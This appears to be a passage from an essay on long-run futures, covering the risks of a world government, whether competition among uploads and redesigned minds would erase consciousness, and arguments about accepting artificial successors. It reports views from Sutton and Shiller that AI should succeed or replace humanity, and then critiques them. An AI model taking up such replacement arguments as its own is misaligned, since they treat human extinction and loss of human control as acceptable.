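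Assadi concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future requires a specific set of very confident beliefs, but this depends on what counts as dismissing it. About 78% confidence in each condition, given that the earlier ones had failed, would bring the bound down to 1%. That is fairly high confidence, but most people wouldn't call it certainty. The formula does show that moderate doubt about all three conditions leaves a substantial risk.

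### The trouble with a world government

A singleton has no external rivals, but selection can continue inside it. Officials who are good at gaining power will tend to replace those who are good at their jobs. Bostrom accepts that a singleton would have to keep reshaping its internal competition, or some group might grow strong enough to overthrow its constitution.

A world government could also decay for lack of rivals. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson (2021) observes that software, legal systems, firms and empires tend to become rigid with age. In software, each change connects parts that used to be separate, until the program is so hard to change that people discard it and start again. Whole industries keep improving because new firms can replace old ones, but nothing could replace a world government. Hanson doesn't claim to know whether it would rot, and he asks whether keeping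 it simple and modular would be enough to prevent that.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could maintain a variety of societies to reduce such dangers. These societies could learn from each other's mistakes, much as countries do now. But the more freedom they had to compete, the more closely the singleton would have to watch for a society that grew by giving up whatever the singleton was meant to protect.

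A world government might also break up. Assadi points out that even one lasting a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can support life. A government with a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing each year would last about that long on average. It could still do lasting good if it survived until defence became easy or until it had sent out colonists who would keep its laws. But if it collapsed earlier, its successors would start competing again.

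Civilisations from elsewhere raise the same problem. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that competition could restart each time two civilisations meet, but sets the issue aside. A world government isn't a singleton by Bostrom's definition if aliens or independent colonies are within reach. A civilisation that had spent its resources on eudaemonic life could meet one that had spent everything on expansion. Shulman's advice to expand first and spend later would help only if the civilisation followed it before knowing whether it had neighbours.

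The most serious objection is that the government might be terrible and permanent. Today, a badly run country may fall behind its neighbours, lose people to them or copy their better ideas. Bostrom admits that none of these remedies would work in a bad singleton. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* similarly argues that people harmed by a world government's policies would have nowhere else to go. Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that a global totalitarian state could become more stable by refusing all change, which a country with rivals can't do for long without falling behind. Bostrom thinks surveillance and mind control might make a singleton last for ever, and they would work just as well for a tyrant.

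The earlier figures give a rough idea of how safe a world government would have to be. Without one, the chance of an evolutionary future was 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. Suppose a world government would always prevent an evolutionary future, and permanent tyranny would be as bad as that future. Creating a world government would then reduce the total risk only if its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny was below 42%, or below 21% for someone who considers tyranny twice as bad.

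Assadi thinks multilateral coordination may be more promising, and the formula somewhat supports this. Raising the chance of a world government from 30% to 40% would lower the bound from 29.4% to 25.2%. Raising the chance of strong coordination by the same amount would lower it equally, without putting one government in charge of everyone. In *Brightening the Skies*, Ian Crawford proposes something in between, with a stronger United Nations or a World Space Agency in the near term and eventually federal planetary and interplanetary governments. He is replying to the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who fears that settling space will lead to devastating wars and totalitarian rule.

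But coordination strong enough to restrain every competitor permanently would have some of the same dangers as a world government. Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, and someone who disagreed with its rules would have no more chance of leaving than they would under a world government.

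## Would the success of such minds be a loss?

Whether a world government is worth the risk of permanent tyranny depends on how bad the alternative would be. Bostrom's worst case is a world run by minds that feel nothing. So the first question is whether competition would preserve consciousness, or subjective experience. Tasting honey and being in pain are examples of such experience, which a thermostat presumably lacks.

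### What feeling might be good for

Selection acts on what an organism does, so it can't favour an inner state that makes no difference to behaviour. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, use this point against philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. If consciousness lets animals do something they couldn't do without it, a zombie couldn't do it either, and so would behave differently from a person.

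Biologists and philosophers have proposed many such abilities. Ginsburg and Jablonka link consciousness to open-ended learning that combines several senses with memory. Brown and Birch suggest that pleasant and unpleasant feelings put different needs on a common scale, which helps an animal that is hungry, thirsty and in danger decide what to do first.

Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025), in *The value of consciousness*, propose that feelings roughly indicate what is good or bad for an organism's survival. You pull your hand off a hot stove before it hurts, and then you learn from the pain to stay away from stoves. People with a condition called pain asymbolia can say where they are injured but don't care, and they don't protect themselves in the usual ways.

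On these accounts, consciousness comes with abilities that stay useful. An upload that can't learn from mistakes or choose between urgent tasks will lose its job to one that can.

### Cheaper ways to do the same work

A useful trait can still be replaceable. Fitch and colleagues discuss feathers, which help birds fly, but bats and helicopters fly without them. Similarly, consciousness might just be how animals happen to learn and make choices, and engineers might find another way. Moncoucy and colleagues concede that unconscious systems could in principle do everything they describe. They call this either pure speculation or something that would take a different evolutionary history from ours, but artificial minds would have a different history.

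The brain does some sophisticated work without awareness. People with damage to the visual cortex sometimes insist they can't see an object but respond to it correctly, a condition called blindsight. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey studied a monkey named Helen after surgeons had removed her visual cortex. She could still use her eyes to guide fairly complex behaviour, although she apparently lacked normal visual experience. This is evidence that some visual processing doesn't need consciousness, but it doesn't show whether a whole mind could work without it.

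Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, argue that machines could reach any level of intelligence without awareness. Animals plan by imagining what might happen, and imagining uses some of the same brain circuits as seeing. Those circuits can also trigger automatic reactions such as fear. An animal that confused an imagined predator with a real one would flee when there was no danger, so it needs a sense of what is actually happening. A machine without such automatic reactions wouldn't have this problem.

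Their definition of awareness is narrow, however. It covers telling the present apart from the past while representing oneself, and they don't claim that this is all of consciousness. A robot that plans has to do something similar to avoid braking for imagined obstacles, but it could do so by labelling some of its data "simulated", which few people would call a feeling. The argument also applies less to uploads, which would inherit our reflexes and so would need to keep imagined dangers separate from real ones until somebody edited the reflexes out.

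What competition could remove also depends on what consciousness is. According to *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), most scientific accounts treat it as a kind of information processing, which could carry over to computer programs. *Consciousness at sea* describes two more extreme positions. Some higher-order theories, which connect consciousness with a mind's awareness of its own states, suggest that it evolved recently, with language or other sophisticated human ways of thinking. Other accounts treat it as fundamental to all life. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* adds the possibility that it is a by-product of complex brains and has no use of its own. These positions have different implications for future minds:

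| If consciousness is... | An exact upload | A cheaper redesign |
|---|---|---|
| a kind of information processing | is conscious | stays conscious if it keeps that kind of processing |
| awareness of one's own mental states | is conscious | may lose consciousness if it stops monitoring itself |
| fundamental to life and found only there | isn't conscious | isn't conscious |
| a by-product of complex brains | is conscious if the copy includes whatever produces it | could lose consciousness without working any worse |

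In the last row, consciousness could disappear even if competition didn't favour unconscious minds. Suppose each redesign has a 1% chance of destroying consciousness, nobody notices, and no later redesign restores it. After 100 redesigns, about 37% of lineages would still be conscious, and after 500, fewer than 1%. In Price's equation, this loss would appear in the transmission term.

Even if feelings survived, they might lose what we value in them. Moncoucy and colleagues argue that experiences that began as signals became ends in themselves. Sweetness once led our ancestors to scarce energy, but people now eat sugar for its taste until it harms them. People also parachute off cliffs for the thrill. A lineage that kept the signals but stopped pursuing them for their own sake would waste less, so competition might favour minds that feel hunger and fear but never do anything for fun.

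*Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* concludes that there is no definitive answer yet on whether consciousness has a function. Even a definitive answer for animals wouldn't settle whether engineers could find a substitute for consciousness that uses fewer resources.

### A world with nobody in it

Bostrom thinks that a society of unconscious minds could be more intelligent and intricate than anything that exists today and still be, in a sense, "uninhabited". He notes that corporations and states are very complicated, but most people don't think they have experiences beyond those of their members, and we close down a corporation without regret if it no longer benefits anyone. We also don't think it wrong to delete a piece of code, or to remove part of a brain if the patient is better off without it. In his view, an alien system as complex as a human brain would matter for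 its own sake only if it could have conscious experience.

The material such minds are made of would make no fundamental moral difference. Bostrom objects to the uninhabited society because its machines are not conscious, so a world of conscious machines with good lives would escape his objection. An expert survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), lists an argument that such machines are possible. In this argument, a conscious brain is replaced bit by bit with artificial parts that do the same work. If experience depended on biology, it would fade or vanish during the replacement while the person went on thinking exactly as before, which seems implausible.

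That argument is much stronger for exact uploads than for their descendants, because it assumes that the mind's organisation stays the same. In Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, that organisation changes.

Bostrom also calls it a disaster if eudaemonic agents survive with a shrinking share of resources. How bad this would be depends on what the other agents are like. Suppose eudaemonic agents end up with 1% of all resources. If the other 99% supports no experience, the world achieves 1% of the value it could have. If the 99% supports lives half as good per unit of resources, the world achieves about 50%.

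A universe without experience would be better than one in which selection had produced conscious but miserable minds. And someone who thinks that knowledge or beauty has value even when nobody experiences it wouldn't consider a society with no conscious members worthless.

### Accepting strange descendants

Hanson is more willing than Bostrom to accept descendants unlike us. In *The Age of Em*, he argues that habits and attitudes changed in the past more because people adapted to new conditions than because of moral progress, so we should expect much of what our descendants do to seem wrong to us, just as much of what we do would have seemed wrong to our ancestors. He doesn't conclude that every such future is good, but he is fairly hopeful about the lives of uploads and of settlers on the space frontier.

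This is a good reason to distrust our first reaction to an unfamiliar way of life. It is a weaker reply to the fear that such minds would have no experiences, since our ancestors' descendants still had them.

Other writers welcome artificial successors. Moravec, who called them our "mind children", compared humanity to ageing parents whose children go off to seek their own fortunes. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that we should prepare for AI to succeed us and not resist it. He asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient. The philosopher Derek Shiller went further in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), arguing that if we could create artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction so that they could have the planet's resources.

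Shiller's argument depends on the successors having good lives, so it gives him no reason to welcome unconscious ones. He also has to assume that making room for better lives can justify ending the human species, which many people would reject even if they were sure the new creatures were happy. Moravec's comparison of the successors to children is persuasive partly because parents know their children have feelings. Sutton appeals to the successors' greatness, but if Bostrom is right, a great intellect that experiences nothing doesn't matter for its own sake.

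None of the three requires successors to be selected by competition. Someone who agreed with Shiller would have good reason to design those successors carefully, since the minds that multiply fastest might not have the best lives.

### From "fitter" to "better"

If other minds outcompeted us, that would not mean they deserved to. Bostrom asks us to imagine a plague that kills every mammal. The germ would have proved fitter, but nobody would think its victory was a good thing. He suspects that few people would openly say that the winners deserve to win, but that some hold related ideas, such as deference to the natural order.

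The example refutes the claim that whatever wins must be better, but not the claims that winning is some evidence of being better or that we should take selection into account when we decide what to do. Hanson defends a version of the last claim in *Neo Social Darwinism*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He argues that if you want to promote something long after your death, you need to promote things now that will last, or lead to other things that last, and that will keep supporting what you care about. Natural selection is our main account of which things last, so you can use it to decide how to proceed. Since you are inclined to promote this goal, people like you are the most likely to promote it later, and one common strategy is to help them multiply.

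Hanson accepts that this makes evolution a means and places no limit on what anyone may want. But he expects evolutionary considerations to influence people's strategies so heavily that evolving well will seem almost like a goal in itself. He says his view doesn't obviously recommend war, racism or genocide, because aggression provokes retaliation and potential victims might make better allies. He can't guarantee that it will never recommend them, but he doubts that people always obey their moral principles, and he points out that cultural evolution may outlast those principles.

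A commenter objected that predicting what we'll end up doing can't show that we should do it. Hanson answered that he was only telling people how to get what they already want. That answer works, but it means his argument doesn't support the step from "fitter" to "better". On his argument, people who want the future to contain happy minds have reason to find out what would help such minds spread, and perhaps to stop unconscious competitors from spreading.

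Another commenter argued that morality is as independent of evolution as physics is, even though cultures learn about both as they evolve. A second replied that fitness would then be evidence of a good morality, just as it is of good physics. The comparison fails where the truth isn't useful. A society with false beliefs about physics builds bridges that collapse, but a society that wrongly thinks slaves don't matter may grow richer and conquer its neighbours. *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* holds that Darwin's theory makes no difference to whether good or evil predominates in the world, and that only experience can settle the question.

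A critic of economic Darwinism, the idea that money-maximisers will eventually dominate the market, also argues that you have no reason to adopt the winner's values even if your own cause is hopeless. The critic doubts, too, that selection produces pure maximisers. Economists say that a firm maximises profit by setting its price where marginal revenue equals marginal cost, yet most firms add a markup to their costs. Selection also eliminates losers more than it picks a single winner. Between 1945 and 2000, the world's airlines made a total profit of 0.8% of revenue, and over the following decade they lost more than they had ever made. They still carried passengers and paid their staff, which has value even if shareholders get nothing.

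The same critic argues that organisms partly decide what counts as fit. Peahens' preferences made a huge tail worth growing for peacocks, and the critic regards this as a kind of freedom. Future minds might likewise reward one another for art or kindness, or for something as worthless as destroying wealth at a potlatch. This freedom would give them some choice over their future, but we might not approve of that future.

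Assadi thinks that what is good may be somewhat correlated with what competition favours, because the world contains many good things and is largely the result of evolution. But he sees no reason to assume the correlation is perfect, and with an imperfect one we could lose a great deal of value if the best futures are far better than merely good ones.

To see how costly, suppose there are a million possible futures, and that fitness and goodness both follow a bell curve with correlation $r$. The fittest future will be about 4.86 standard deviations above average in fitness, and typically $4.86r$ above average in goodness. The best future will be about 4.86 above average in goodness. If each standard deviation of goodness makes a future ten times as valuable, the fittest future is typically worth

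$$10^{-4.86(1-r)}$$

times as much as the best one. With a correlation of 0.9, that is about a third. With a correlation of 0.5, it is less than half of one percent, so competition would cost us more than 99% of the possible value. That could qualify as value erosion in Dafoe's sense, even though the fittest future would still be about 270 times as valuable as a middling one. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would actually be, and nobody has measured the correlation.
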